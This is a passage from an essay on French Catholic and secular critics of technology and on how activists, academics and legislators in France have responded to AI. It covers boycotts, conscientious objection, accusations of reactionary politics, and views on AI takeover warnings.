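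*Limite* came closest to Bernanos's theme in April 2017, when its cover showed a robot doing a person's job, with the headline "Le Grand Remplacement (le vrai !)" ("The Great Replacement (the real one!)"). Far-right writers use "great replacement" for their conspiracy theory that immigrants are replacing the French population.

Despite such jokes, the magazine's identity remained unsettled. Its editors had hoped to set aside marriage and bioethics and work on what the two camps had in common. Several founders moved to the far right, and the journalist Eugénie Bastié left the editorial team in October 2019. Lesch thinks her departure eased tensions. Piccarreta closed *Limite* in October 2022, after 27 issues. According to Lesch, he did not want a magazine that criticized capitalism to be grouped with the reactionary critics of modernity.

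Lesch blames naivety about allies and vague words such as "integral", which could mean either including everyone or a complete Catholic doctrine that excluded many people. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six weeks after the last issue, so the writers, who had put a robot on the magazine's cover, no longer had a magazine in which to discuss it.

### Ellul as patron saint of a conference

The Semaines sociales de France, a Catholic lay organization that has held study sessions on social questions since 1904, took a much gentler line. It held its session on AI in Bordeaux, Ellul's city, on 15 and 16 November 2025. In the proceedings, *La révolution de l’IA, un défi éthique et démocratique* (2026), the organization's president, Isabelle de Gaulmyn, places the meeting under the patronage of Leo XIV, Ellul and a boy she calls Jimmy, who has Down's syndrome and whom AI had helped to do more for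 himself.

De Gaulmyn credits Ellul with warning that what matters is the place technique occupies in people's minds, not technique itself. That is a fair reading of Ellul's book on the technological bluff. But Ellul also taught that nobody can separate a technique's good effects from its bad ones, and Jimmy's case makes that view uncomfortable. If Ellul was right, a society that wants the help Jimmy gets must also accept whatever else comes with it.

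The organizers evidently thought people could choose. One of them, Sophie de Ravinel, said they had come to help people judge how to use new technologies, not to oppose such technologies on principle. Mathieu Guillermin, a physicist and philosopher at the Catholic University of Lyon, advised his listeners neither to refuse AI nor to rush headlong into it.

In its *Manifeste pour une IA éthique et démocratique* (2025), Semaines sociales de France refuses to let algorithms take charge of hiring, assessing and managing staff. It also tells individuals not to delegate human relationships, moral judgment or creativity to AI.

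Refusing particular uses in this way looks feasible. Since February 2025, European law has forbidden employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software can serve both the forbidden and the permitted uses, so lawmakers have banned one use of a tool while allowing another. Enforcing the ban is harder, because a manager can look at a score and say that the decision was his own.

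The manifesto's best idea is that everyone should have access to health care, education, justice and information without having to use AI. If a pension office replaced its counter with a chatbot, a widow could avoid AI only by giving up her survivor's pension. Smaller penalties already exist. Casse-rôles (2025), a feminist and anarchist magazine, reports a campaign group's complaint that some train tickets cost less if the passenger uses a smartphone. A law requiring offices to keep a counter open would let people avoid AI, whether they object to it or merely find chatbots difficult.

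Guillermin briefly mentioned AI takeover, saying that some people warn of AI more intelligent than us that we could no longer control. He brought this up while describing the talk of a great wave that makes everyone feel late and obliged to hurry. This is an odd context for the warning, because most people who believe it want everyone to slow down.

### The technocritical groups

The secular campaigners belong to *technocritique*, which criticizes technology as a social order rather than particular misuses of it. Much of it has no Christian origin. A Bordeaux doctoral thesis, *De l'Encyclopédie des Nuisances à la pensée anti-industrielle* (2019), traces French anti-industrial thought to the *Encyclopédie des Nuisances* ("Encyclopedia of Nuisances"), a journal that former Situationists and their friends founded in 1984. But readers moved between the traditions. The journal's publishing house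 published a French edition of the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in 1998 and reissued Charbonneau's *Le Jardin de Babylone* in 2002. *Que faire de la théologie de Jacques Ellul ?* (Sibille, 2022) describes growing interest in Ellul among ecological activists, who did not always know what to do with his theology.

Pièces et main d'œuvre, the Grenoble group that publicized the new edition of Charbonneau's *L'État*, has been writing against the city's laboratories since about 2000. Its best-known refusal came when the French government organized public debates on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010. The group's slogan was "Participer, c'est accepter" ("To take part is to accept"), and protesters disrupted several of the meetings. They argued that the state had already built the laboratories, so the public could only help it look democratic. The suspicion was reasonable, but opponents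 who stay out of a debate, or drown it out, also lose the chance to persuade undecided people.

Pièces et main d'œuvre's position on AI is close to that of Bernanos. The group accuses technocrats of turning the planet into a machine-world and then populating it with "hommes-machines" ("machine-men"). It mainly opposes transhumanism, so the danger it describes is that engineers will alter people while other people still give the orders.

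Technologos draws most directly on Ellul. His readers founded the association in 2012, the centenary of his birth, and it mostly organizes lectures and conferences about technique. Écran total ("Total Screen") began at about the same time. Its first members included sheep farmers who refused to fit their animals with the electronic ear tags that European rules required, and social workers and teachers joined them. A farmer with sixty ewes can tell them apart by sight, so the tags mainly serve inspectors, who cannot. Farmers who refused the tags risked losing their subsidies. The network seems to have grown out of grievances at work rather than out of reading Ellul, though he could have used the farmers as an example.

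### Anti-Tech Resistance

Anti-Tech Resistance (ATR), by contrast, wants to dismantle the whole technological system and return to pre-industrial tools. Its members founded the group in France in 2022 and took most of their thinking from Kaczynski, according to Wikipedia's *Anti-Tech Resistance*. Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995, but ATR works openly and is known only for legal activism. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that studies anti-technology violence, also describes the group's methods as legal and non-violent, and reports that it now calls itself Anti-Tech Revolution.

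*Lille : l’« Offensive » des techies néo-bolcheviques*, a sympathetic text on the website of the Grenoble group Pièces et main d’œuvre, calls Kaczynski's murders stupid and repugnant. It also says that ATR's "central committee" recruits by sending missionaries to found a cell in each city. The one who came to Lille was a friendly, long-haired science teacher who lived in his truck and wanted to stop the spread of AI.

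ATR is linked to Ellul through Kaczynski, who wanted readers of his book *Anti-Tech Revolution* to act. According to *Livre sur le mouvement anti-tech*, a reader's notes on the book, its preface mentions Ellul's *The Technological Society* as the kind of book that helpless people read to feel better.

ATR is also the exception in raising the risk of human extinction. On 20 November 2024 its members protested at the European Cyber Week, a security and defence event in Rennes, and forced the cancellation of a conference there. Anti-Tech Resistance's press release, *European Cyber Week* (2024), says that eminent scientists consider AI "the main existential threat to the human species" and asks what will happen when terrorists get hold of extremely powerful systems. Most of the text, however, is about harms already under way, including lost jobs, surveillance, the Israeli army's use of AI in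 Gaza, and chip factories near Grenoble that the group says pollute 29,000 cubic metres of water a day.

ATR did not name the scientists. Few of the researchers who fear extinction would accept its remedy, because they generally want to stop or restrict the most advanced AI, while ATR hopes to set off a cascade of failures that would end industrial technology, including the refrigerators that keep insulin usable. ATR relies on refusal, but if it succeeded, it would harm diabetics more than almost any act of sabotage would.

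### Hiatus

The broadest coalition formed just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. In Le Monde's *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (2025), an opinion piece from 6 February, more than twenty organizations writing as Hiatus called for resistance to the mass deployment of AI. They included the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's main human rights league. heise online's *France* reported that trade unions also joined.

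The Hiatus coalition's founding text, *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux* (2025), objects that all of society is being ordered to adapt to a new buzzword. Ellul might have made the same objection, but the manifesto does not mention him, superintelligence or human extinction. The coalition complains about exploited workers in poorer countries, discrimination, and managers who use AI to tighten their control. It also says that people in trades from farming to the arts are losing their skills, and that public offices use AI to make austerity workable.

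La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* lists the coalition's demands as democratic control over AI and "a drastic limitation of its uses". The coalition accepts that some applications might serve the general interest. The phrase "and its world" echoes the slogan of the protesters at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, who opposed "the airport and its world".

Hiatus's demands for democratic control of AI and for limits on it could conflict. At the Bordeaux session, the journalist Mélinée Le Priol cited audience figures showing that four in ten French people used a chatbot every month, as did eight in ten of those aged 15 to 25. Voters with real control over AI might well ask for more of it, and Hiatus would then have to decide which demand mattered more. Its members could answer, correctly, that people who use a chatbot have not agreed to an algorithm that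 scores benefit claimants. This suggests that voters might support limits on some uses much more readily than on others.

The network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer (2025) makes a friendlier criticism in *Faut-il critiquer l'IA ?*. He says he generally agrees with these organizations but thinks their appeal is misdirected because it gives AI too large a role. His point applies best to the passage on austerity, since a ministry that wants to save money can replace its public service counters with an ordinary website, as French ministries did for years before ChatGPT.

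### Objectors in the universities

Refusal has spread furthest among people who teach and do research. In late 2025, members of Atécopol, a political ecology workshop in Toulouse, published a manifesto in which staff of universities, research bodies and schools declare their conscientious objection to generative AI in their institutions. They consider it incompatible with the rationality and humanism they are supposed to represent. Six months later, the manifesto had 3,400 signatures, according to the University of Montpellier's programme. That is a respectable number for a petition but a small share of the staff in these institutions, since the education ministry alone employs well over a million people.

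In *IAg et ESR* (2026), slides for a talk in Lyon, the computer scientist Florence Maraninchi lists the manifesto beside a February 2025 article, "Why I don't use ChatGPT", under the heading "Overton window", the term for the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming absurd. Within a year, refusal had grown from an individual's explanation into a collective position. In *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), teachers from many countries also reject the technology, calling it corrosive to students' agency. Their objection is close to Mounier's concern for a person's initiative, though that doesn't show that they had read him.

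Benoît Labourdette, who runs workshops on digital culture, replied to the Toulouse group within weeks. In *The Dead End of Digital Conscientious Objection*, Labourdette (2025) calls the group's wish to resist healthy but thinks critics cannot stand outside the technology. He would rather they learned to use it critically.

The history of conscientious objection offers a partial answer. From 1963, French law let men who objected to military service do civilian work instead, for twice as long. They still paid taxes that bought tanks, but this did not make their refusal to carry a gun meaningless. A lecturer can likewise refuse to mark with AI while her email provider uses it to filter spam. She risks less than the objectors did, however. They had to serve extra months, whereas most lecturers have no legal duty to use AI and so far risk little more than disapproval.

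In June 2026, about 150 public figures, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, the novelist Hervé Le Tellier and the comics artist Enki Bilal, called for a boycott of generative AI. Clubic's *Annie Ernaux, Hervé Le Tellier, Enki Bilal... Près de 150 personnalités* (2026) reports that they were worried about emotional dependence and damage to people's mental abilities.

The same month, the activist group Scientifiques en rébellion ("Scientists in Rebellion") proposed a "Sans-IAg" label for work made without generative AI, in fields from teaching to journalism. The label would help readers who want to refuse AI but cannot tell where it has been used. It would also be hard to apply reliably. For example, AgoraVox's repost of the proposal, *Plaidoyer pour un label Sans-IAg* (2026), appears under an image credited to AI.

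The latest and most precise demand came in November, when several hundred scientists asked doctoral schools to forbid the use of generative AI in writing theses (La Relève et La Peste, *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative*, 2026). They mention pirated books, badly paid data workers, and data centres that compete with their neighbours for water and electricity. But their central argument is that a doctorate exists to teach someone how to do research, and that a candidate who hands over the writing may never learn.

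This argument is stronger than a general complaint about AI because it depends on what a thesis is for. If a thesis is meant to train its writer, having a machine write it defeats the purpose, even if the text is perfect. The same objection hardly applies to a hospital that just needs a summary of ten thousand scans. The Turkish school experiment with chatbots gives the argument some support, although those pupils were much younger and were learning mathematics. The results for the chatbot version that only gave hints also count against a complete ban.

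### Where a refusal has force

None of this has visibly slowed the adoption of AI in France. Just before the 2025 summit, as Hiatus launched its appeal, President Macron announced 109 billion euros of investment in AI, much of it for data centres. ATR can point to the cancelled conference in Rennes and to Anne Hidalgo, then mayor of Paris, who dropped her talk at Sadin's counter-summit after ATR disrupted the event to protest her invitation.

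A few weeks after Ernaux and the others signed their boycott, Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) pointed out that boycotts have limited reach because many of AI's customers are businesses. A novelist can stop using a chatbot, but she has no say over whether her insurer uses one to assess her claim. Clubic suggests that law and regulation would work better.

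Data centres offer campaigners a more promising target because they need land, permits and a connection to the grid. In Marseille, where many undersea cables come ashore, a collective called Le Nuage était sous nos pieds ("The Cloud Was under Our Feet") has campaigned against new data centres since 2024, arguing that they take electricity the city needs for other things. Charbonneau would have recognized the method of opposing such facilities outright rather than trying to manage them.

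The campaign against the airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes shows that refusal can work. The government abandoned the project in January 2018, after opponents had occupied the site for years. The precedent is uncomfortable for anyone who also wants democratic control, because 55 percent of voters in the surrounding department had supported the airport in a 2016 consultation. French opponents of data centres have won nothing on that scale, and there is little sign that they have changed the government's plans.

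Refusal is most effective when an institution cannot do without the people who refuse. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will take this power from workers. A publisher who can get a passable translation from a machine has less reason to listen to a translator who won't correct its drafts. Doctoral examiners have more power, because a French university cannot award a doctorate without a jury. They can question a candidate for as long as they like about why she chose her method and what she would do if it failed, and refuse to pass her if she cannot answer. They don't need software to detect machine-written theses, and such software would often be wrong.

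## Nostalgia and reaction: the charges against French Christian technocritique

Anyone in France who campaigns against a technology can expect to be called reactionary. The word covers four accusations against French Christian technocritique: that it idealizes life before industry, that it served or resembled the authoritarian right, that its idea of human nature leads to conservative positions on sex and reproduction, and that only well-off people can afford to refuse technology. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because a writer could be guilty of one and not the others.

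### Life before the machines

The accusation of nostalgia fits Bernanos best, because he contrasts the robots with an older France that formed free men. Georges Marchais, the leader of the French Communist Party, raised the usual objection to such views in 1980 when he asked whether people who praise the state of nature were ready to see infant mortality, epidemics and ruined harvests again. Pièces et main d’œuvre quote him with contempt, but it is a fair question, because roughly one baby in four in France in 1750 died before its first birthday.

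That France was also less free than Bernanos suggests. A lord could often force his peasants to grind their grain at his watermill for a fee, and some lords seized or smashed hand mills so that nobody could avoid paying. Centuries before the spinning jenny, powerful men were using machines to end the independence that simple tools gave people.

Charbonneau is harder to accuse of nostalgia, since he said in 1937 that he did not want a return to nature. The charge fits Anti-Tech Resistance better, because the group wants to bring back pre-industrial tools. Pièces et main d'œuvre denies wanting any such return and says none is possible anyway, because people will have to live among the permanent waste of two centuries of industry.

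### Bernanos from Drumont to de Gaulle

As a young man Bernanos belonged to the Camelots du roi, who sold Action française's newspaper and fought its opponents in the street. He went to prison for it in 1909, and later edited a royalist weekly in Rouen. He had left Action française by the time Pope Pius XI condemned it in 1926, but he still defended it. He didn't break for good with its leader, Charles Maurras, until 1932.

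The year before that break he published *La Grande Peur des bien-pensants* ("The Great Fear of the Right-Thinking"), an admiring book about Édouard Drumont. Drumont had written *La France juive* (1886), an enormously popular antisemitic book, and his newspaper campaigned against Captain Dreyfus. Bernanos largely accepted Drumont's picture of a country that Jewish financiers had bought up while respectable Catholics looked on. In the last pages he predicts a society without God, organized with mathematical rigour, in which free men will be unable to breathe. The book therefore contains both his antisemitism and his criticism of mechanical civilization.

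His later record is very different. He sympathized at first with the military rising in Spain, and one of his sons joined the Falange, the Spanish fascist party. The killings in Majorca changed his mind, and he lost many friends on the right by saying so in print. From Brazil he denounced Pétain and supported de Gaulle. In 1944 he wrote that the word "antisemite" horrified him more and more, because Hitler had dishonoured it for ever. The wording oddly implies that the word had once been honourable, and he never gave up his admiration for Drumont.

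When Bernanos blamed "speculators" for the excesses of mechanical progress, readers of Drumont would have pictured Jews. But his argument about vanity and profit does not depend on the speculators being Jewish, since it is just as true or false of a Catholic coat-maker. Antisemites could also be enthusiastic about machines. Pièces et main d'œuvre give the example of Henry Ford, an antisemite who pioneered the assembly line.

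### Fascists without knowing it?

The Israeli historian Zeev Sternhell made a much broader accusation in *Ni droite, ni gauche* ("Neither Right nor Left", 1983). He treated fascism as a revolt against liberalism and materialism whose main ideas French writers had worked out before 1914. He thought the young groups of the 1930s, including Mounier's, had helped spread these ideas, sometimes without realizing it. His earlier work, which Histoire engagée (2026) discusses, traced the nationalist right to the supporters of General Boulanger in the 1880s, who mixed radical republicanism with xenophobia and antisemitism.

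Some facts support Sternhell. In November 1933 Ordre nouveau published an open letter to Hitler that combined criticism with some praise. Mounier attended a congress on corporatism in fascist Rome in 1935. After the defeat of 1940 he restarted *Esprit* with Vichy's permission and lectured at Uriage, a school where the regime trained young leaders. But *Esprit* had opposed the Munich agreement, and Vichy banned the review in August 1941. It jailed Mounier in 1942, and he went on hunger strike.

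Most leading French historians rejected Sternhell's thesis. Berstein (1984), in *La France des années trente allergique au fascisme*, objected that Sternhell had no precise definition of fascism and relied on false analogies. He considered the intellectuals drawn to fascism marginal. The debate was still going on thirty years later, when Berstein and Michel Winock edited a volume about it, *Fascisme français ?* (2014). Traverso (2014), in *L’histoire des idées de Zeev Sternhell*, also examines the limits of Sternhell's method.

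The complaint about definition seems right for the personalists. Mounier was a fascist if disliking parliaments and materialism is enough to make someone one, but not if fascism also requires a leader, a mass party and devotion to the state. Ellul and Charbonneau were further from fascism still. Vaillant notes that they freely called themselves anarchists and socialists, and later protested against nuclear power stations and the army's base at Larzac. Sternhell still had a point about consequences. After the riots of 1934, a young writer who told his readers that parliament was finished was helping its enemies, whatever he thought of them.

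### Ferry and the Nazi nature laws

The philosopher Luc Ferry, later education minister, moved the comparison from politics to nature. In *Le Nouvel Ordre écologique* ("The New Ecological Order", 1992), he recalled that between 1933 and 1935 Hitler's government passed laws protecting animals, game and landscapes. He thought contemporary deep ecologists, who wanted to give nature a value independent of people, shared the Nazis' hostility to modern humanism. But he accepted an ecology that protects nature for the sake of human beings.

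Charbonneau passes Ferry's test because he valued nature for the sake of human freedom. The Nazi government that passed laws to protect landscapes also built motorways and rockets, so those laws are weak evidence of how fascists regarded technology.

French history also gives little support to Ferry's comparison. According to La Vie des idées (2021), the far right first showed ecological concerns only in the 1950s, when the antisemitic activist Henry Coston had friends among the pioneers of organic farming. The review distinguishes these concerns from Vichy's cult of the countryside, which valued peasant families and morals and had no interest in preserving species. Charbonneau had written his essay on the feeling for nature well before Coston took up the subject. In *Socio-Ecology of the French Far Right*, François (2022) finds politics of every kind in environmentalism today, from progressive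 to reactionary.

### Sex and reproduction

The charge of reaction has better evidence behind it. The Vatican's *Dignitas Infinita* condemns surrogacy, gender theory and sex change in the same list as poverty and war, and *Nos limites* was written by Catholic ecologists who had opposed same-sex marriage. Some secular critics of technology have faced the same accusation, particularly since Alexis Escudero's *La Reproduction artificielle de l'humain* (2014), which opposed assisted reproduction for everybody. An associate of Pièces et main d'œuvre, who toured bookshops with Escudero, recalls that he was aware of the turmoil in France at the time.

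A zine on Indymedia Nantes (2021) has a chapter on how criticism of technology can turn into a defence of patriarchal order. In December 2025 several groups in Lille accused Pièces et main d'œuvre of sexism, Islamophobia and hostility to queer people. Pièces et main d'œuvre published a reply whose author says that the accusers offer no proof, and that people now use the insult *réac* as if reluctance to adopt new devices and a supposed phobia of sexual minorities were the same thing. He is right that they are different, but that alone does not show that nobody in the group has both.

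Personalism does not settle the question in favour of conservatives. Mounier published the 1936 essay "La femme aussi est une personne" ("Woman Too Is a Person"), and Ellul defended a medical centre that provided abortions. Defining a person as someone who takes initiative and answers for it does not determine who may marry whom. A conservative needs a further premise, that the body people are given shows them how they ought to live. Mounier thought artifice was almost man's nature, so he could not easily have used that premise to object to laboratory techniques.

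Suppose two women go to a clinic to have a child. The objection that every child needs a father depends on a further premise. A personalist might instead object that the clinic offers to rank their embryos by predicted school results. That objection applies equally to a husband and wife.

### Who can afford to refuse?

Charbonneau could live close to nature because the state paid him to teach, and Ellul held a university chair. When Aurélie Lanctôt asked the philosopher Renaud Garcia about people who could not choose such a life, he agreed that this was a real problem. Feminist critics of technology writing in Terrestres (2025) give the similar example of single mothers who need a car to do their shopping. They do not conclude that criticism is a luxury, and they support the struggle against nuclear power and a small movement to bring telephone boxes back to Grenoble, which would let people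 manage without a mobile phone.

In *For More Interactions with Machines*, Labourdette (2025) turns the accusation on critics of AI, saying that they idealize human relationships, which often involve domination, and ignore what machines can do for people the system excludes. A man who writes French badly may prefer a chatbot that drafts his letter to the prefecture to an impatient clerk. A critic who tells him to value human contact has probably been treated more politely by clerks than he has.

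### Workers against machines

The historian François Jarrige gives the fullest defence in *Technocritiques* (2014), which traces opposition to technology over more than two centuries. He shows that much of it came from people who were neither comfortable nor conservative. Farm labourers were already breaking threshing machines in the 1780s, and printers, tailors and hatters attacked machines in the towns. According to Mabi (2016), in *Comment arrêter le progrès*, Jarrige finds that the English Luddites of 1811 and 1812 objected to mechanization that favoured unskilled labour over their own, and did not reject progress on principle. Jarrige also thinks that optimists about technology invented the demand that people "adapt", which let them dismiss as backward anyone who would not.

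The left also has a tradition of technocritique. In his 2017 review of Serge Audier in La Vie des idées, Jarrige names the anarchists Kropotkin and Bakunin and the lesser-known *naturiens* of the 1890s. In *Technocritiques* he adds Gandhi, who defended village crafts against British industry. Jarrige notes that colonial administrators liked to say the peoples they ruled had no aptitude for technique, a claim Mounier repeated while defending machines.

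Some of the history makes the tradition harder to defend. Between about 1850 and 1945 most of the left came to believe in progress, and Mabi reports that reactionary and traditionalist circles were the exception. Bernanos learned his politics in such circles. Contretemps' *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, a review from the left, objects that Jarrige's word "popular" hides the difference between small masters and wage workers, whose interests often conflicted. It also quotes him describing the pre-industrial tool as an extension of the hand, through which people lived their intimate relation to the world. Bernanos said almost the same thing, and the lord's watermill is a counterexample to both descriptions.

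Jarrige has since extended his defence to AI. In *Le travail au temps de l'IA* (Jarrige, 2025), he says that AI divides work into still smaller pieces, but that workers don't have to accept it as their fate.

### The pamphlet of 2023 and a reply

In 2023 an anonymous pamphlet, *Le Naufrage réactionnaire du mouvement anti-industriel* ("The Reactionary Shipwreck of the Anti-Industrial Movement"), circulated on the French far left. It mostly targeted secular heirs of the Situationists, and such attacks accused them of homophobia, Covid denial and indulgence towards the far right. Collectif Ruptures, a group formed in 2021 to oppose the Covid health pass, answered in Ricochets' *Qui a peur de la critique anti-industrielle ?* ("Who's Afraid of Anti-Industrial Criticism?").

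Ruptures reserves the word "reactionary" for people who want to restore a hierarchical society founded on God, order and tradition. By that definition, the young Bernanos was a reactionary, but Ellul and Charbonneau never were. The group agrees that activists should avoid ties with far-right intellectuals, but it refuses to treat ideas as viruses that spread by quotation. It admits that conspiracy theories were common at marches where it had handed out leaflets. It also concedes that critics of alienation have sometimes despised the people who suffer from it.

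The reply is sensible about quotation but weaker about the company Ruptures keeps. A leaflet for equality at a march full of conspiracy theories may persuade some marchers, or it may just make the march look respectable, and Ruptures has no evidence about which happened.

By 2025 the accusation had grown. The sociologist Franck Cochoy published an essay "for anti-Luddism" which, according to a reply in lundimatin (2025), compares the rejection of AI with racism and sexism. That comparison would need an answer if AI systems had minds that people could wrong, but a lecturer who prefers to mark her students' essays herself rather than use AI is not wronging anyone.

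### The right on both sides of AI

On 11 September 2026, Boulevard Voltaire, a strongly right-wing news site, told readers in the headline of a book review that they are right to worry about AI. Lombard (2026), in *L'IA vous inquiète ?*, writes that AI's promises hide a "dehumanizing monster" that people must urgently resist. Hiatus, the left-wing coalition, could have used the same phrase. Readers can distinguish Boulevard Voltaire's position from that of Hiatus only by asking what each wants to protect and from whom.

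Others on the right want more AI. Regnauld (2026) argues from the left in *La sommation technologique* that French investors and politicians are combining new technology with a conservative social order. He borrows the term "reactionary modernism" from the historian Jeffrey Herf, who used it for Germans who hated the Enlightenment but loved engineering. Ruptures makes a similar point, using the example of Laurent Alexandre, an advocate of transhumanism who, it says, put himself at the service of the far-right leader Jordan Bardella. The Green administration of Bordeaux, the city of Ellul and Charbonneau, has also supported a huge data centre.

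Regnauld also criticizes his own side. He warns that nostalgia for the world before industry can create an opportunity for the political right, and that calls to halt AI don't address the capitalism that funds it. He wants unions, public services and local councils to decide democratically which systems to keep and which to remove.

### Which charges touch the arguments?

A bad motive does not refute an argument, and neither does the fear that Mounier diagnosed in his opponents. Bernanos's antisemitism matters for judging him and for deciding whether to honor him. But the Vichy identity card would show why honest people should hesitate to fill in a form even if he had never regretted a word about Drumont.

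The charge of nostalgia is more serious because some of the arguments compare two periods. Bernanos claims that machines made people docile, which is true only if people were less docile before. If the peasants at the lord's mill obeyed just as readily, he loses his main evidence. Ellul relies on part of the same contrast when he says that earlier societies could refuse techniques and modern ones cannot. Claims about the present alone, such as the finding that Turkish pupils learned less with a chatbot, do not depend on what the past was like.

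Conservative views on sex would damage a case against AI only if that case rested on the idea that whatever is artificial is wrong. Ellul's and Mounier's arguments do not rest on that idea, though some of *Limite*'s did.

If only comfortable people can refuse technology, that weakens the critics' remedies but supports their diagnosis. A single mother cannot give up her car because shops moved to the edge of town as other people started driving, which is the kind of change Charbonneau complained about. Telling her to live more simply is useless. Campaigning for a local shop and a bus might help her, but that takes a council with money rather than a circle of friends in the mountains.

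The charge about the authoritarian right is valid against the arguments on one point. Charbonneau and Ellul made too little of the differences between political regimes, and some later critics do the same. Ruptures describes activists who play down far-right parties because they think that digital control is the real fascism, and cites texts by Pièces et main d'œuvre as an example. Such critics are wrong about technology as well as politics, because a program that scores benefit claimants does much more harm where no judge can stop the minister who uses it.

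## What readers have drawn from the tradition: present harms in France, catastrophe in America

Some French readers of these critics now cite them when dismissing AI takeover scenarios, although the critics gave no good reason to think a takeover unlikely. In the United States, Ellul's most notorious reader was the murderer Ted Kaczynski. A passage Kaczynski wrote about dependence on machines later appeared in a famous warning that new technologies might cause human extinction.

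In the best-known cases, French readers find present harms in the tradition and Americans find catastrophe, but several other cases contradict this pattern. Influence is also hard to prove, because a writer may quote Ellul for decoration or agree with him without having read him. To show influence, we need to find a step in the writer's argument that probably came from Ellul.

### Ellul against the story of the rebel machine

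The essayist Gabriel Azaïs provides the clearest French case. In *Artificial Intelligence, or the End of Technics*, translated from French, he discusses two public statements from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

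Azaïs starts from Ellul's claim that the technical system is already autonomous and that people must recognize this before they can act. He thinks the story of a machine that turns on its makers is right that technology can escape control, but wrong to place the escape in the future and attribute it to a conscious machine that doesn't exist. People who believe the story will therefore watch for an escape that may never come and overlook the one that has already happened. He also thinks AI research is more likely to make people behave like machines than to replace them.

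Ellul's influence on Azaïs is documented. Azaïs quotes Ellul repeatedly and relies on Ellul's unusual idea that modern people have made technique sacred. Someone who had never read Ellul could easily dislike the open letter, but probably not on those grounds.

Experiments published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi count against Azaïs's claim that takeover stories discourage criticism of technology. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat worried more about catastrophe, but no less about bias, disinformation or lost jobs. This does not settle the matter, because reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than growing up with science fiction.

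He also argues that a truly autonomous AI would no longer be a technique, because nobody could use it for anything. That follows from his definition, but an AI that nobody can use could still do harm.

French readers were applying Ellul to AI well before the 2023 warnings. In September 2020, *Affronter le siècle présent*, an article in the Protestant magazine Ensemble, said that AI matched his predictions and pointed to changes in how people live, work, consume and relate to one another. The magazine's interest in everyday life therefore cannot have been a reaction to the 2023 open letter.

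### Bernanos in Parliament

Bernanos also appears in a parliamentary report from November 2024, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), which assessed AI for OPECST, the French Parliament's office for evaluating science and technology. The three members of Parliament, who came from different parties, write in their summary that AI feeds irrational anxieties as well as excessive expectations.

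OPECST's full report, *ChatGPT, et après ?*, has as its epigraph Bernanos's sentence that progress is no longer in man but in technique. According to the minutes in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024), Senator Patrick Chaize explained the choice to colleagues by saying that the sentence shows how closely our societies' development is tied to machines. He also said that people should understand AI rather than fear it, and quoted Marie Curie as saying that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood.

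Bernanos was making a different point. In the rest of his sentence he complains about methods for using "human material" more efficiently, which someone could understand perfectly and still be right to fear. Both documents also give his title, "France against the Robots", as *La France et les robots* ("France and the Robots").

It is hard to see any influence in this quotation. Sabatou and colleagues call AI that surpasses human abilities an uncertain hypothesis, and Senator Corinne Narassiguin told the meeting that it was also distant. Their reasons are technical. They consider predictions fragile when based on scaling laws, the observed regularities in how models improve with more data and computing power, and they cite Yann LeCun, a French AI researcher who thinks current systems lack common sense. A little over a year later, a speaker at OPECST said some developments were arriving faster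 than its members had imagined.

Narassiguin came closer to the tradition when she said that people who fear an existential risk often favour transhumanist remedies. Her example was Elon Musk, who wants to merge people with machines so they can compete with AI. She thought this rested on a kind of denial of human nature. Bernanos might have agreed about Musk, but Musk doesn't represent people such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Benanti, who want to stop superintelligence rather than merge with it.

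### Agreement without a known debt

Pièces et main d'œuvre's *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* is harder to classify. The Grenoble group wrote only the introduction. One of its readers, a physicist who teaches in a secondary school, wrote the main text. He expects no coup by computers and no "apocalyptic singularity", because he thinks people will give up their judgment gladly. His example is drivers, cyclists and hikers who follow a GPS route and would find it odd to choose their own.

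He suspects that some people predict extermination so that everything else about AI will look harmless. He also calls petitions for a moratorium a diversion, and asks how a delay of one, five or ten years would solve a single problem. But he says that pupils hardly used AI for homework four or five years earlier and that it has since made homework pointless, which suggests that a five-year delay would have helped teachers a good deal.

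All of this resembles Bernanos, but the physicist doesn't mention Bernanos, Ellul or Charbonneau. Pièces et main d'œuvre certainly know the tradition, since they helped publicize the new edition of *L'État*. The physicist may know it too, or he may have reached the same view by watching his pupils.

Other French writers reach similar conclusions from different sources. In an article for La Vie des idées (2025), the philosopher Anne Alombert says the open letter's problem is badly posed. She sees a new industrial revolution that automates mental work as earlier ones automated manual work, not the arrival of an algorithmic consciousness. She draws on Simondon and on Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of biology and medicine. In *L’obsolescence programmée de l’intelligence artificielle générative grand public* (2025), Pontoizeau bases a critique of generative AI on Simondon, the German philosopher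 Günther Anders and the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan.

These writers show that people can put present harms first without drawing on Ellul or Bernanos. France has many philosophers of technology, and a critic who had read only Simondon could have written much of what Azaïs wrote.

### What makes the warnings hard to believe

The tradition does give its readers some reasons to distrust warnings of an AI takeover. One is its suspicion of prophecy. Mounier thought people used talk of the apocalypse as an alibi, and Ellul mocked predictions that computers would become humanity's successors.

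Many of Ellul's admirers consider him a prophet. Petaux (2023), in *Synthèse finale du colloque Ellul*, told a conference in Bordeaux that people increasingly see him this way because they now know only the part of his work that anticipated the future. *Jacques Ellul, Prophet of the Tech Age*, in the American Christian magazine *Plough*, suggests that his prophetic manner lost him readers among later philosophers of technology, who preferred narrower case studies. It quotes a prediction that either the end of the world or a new civilization was coming.

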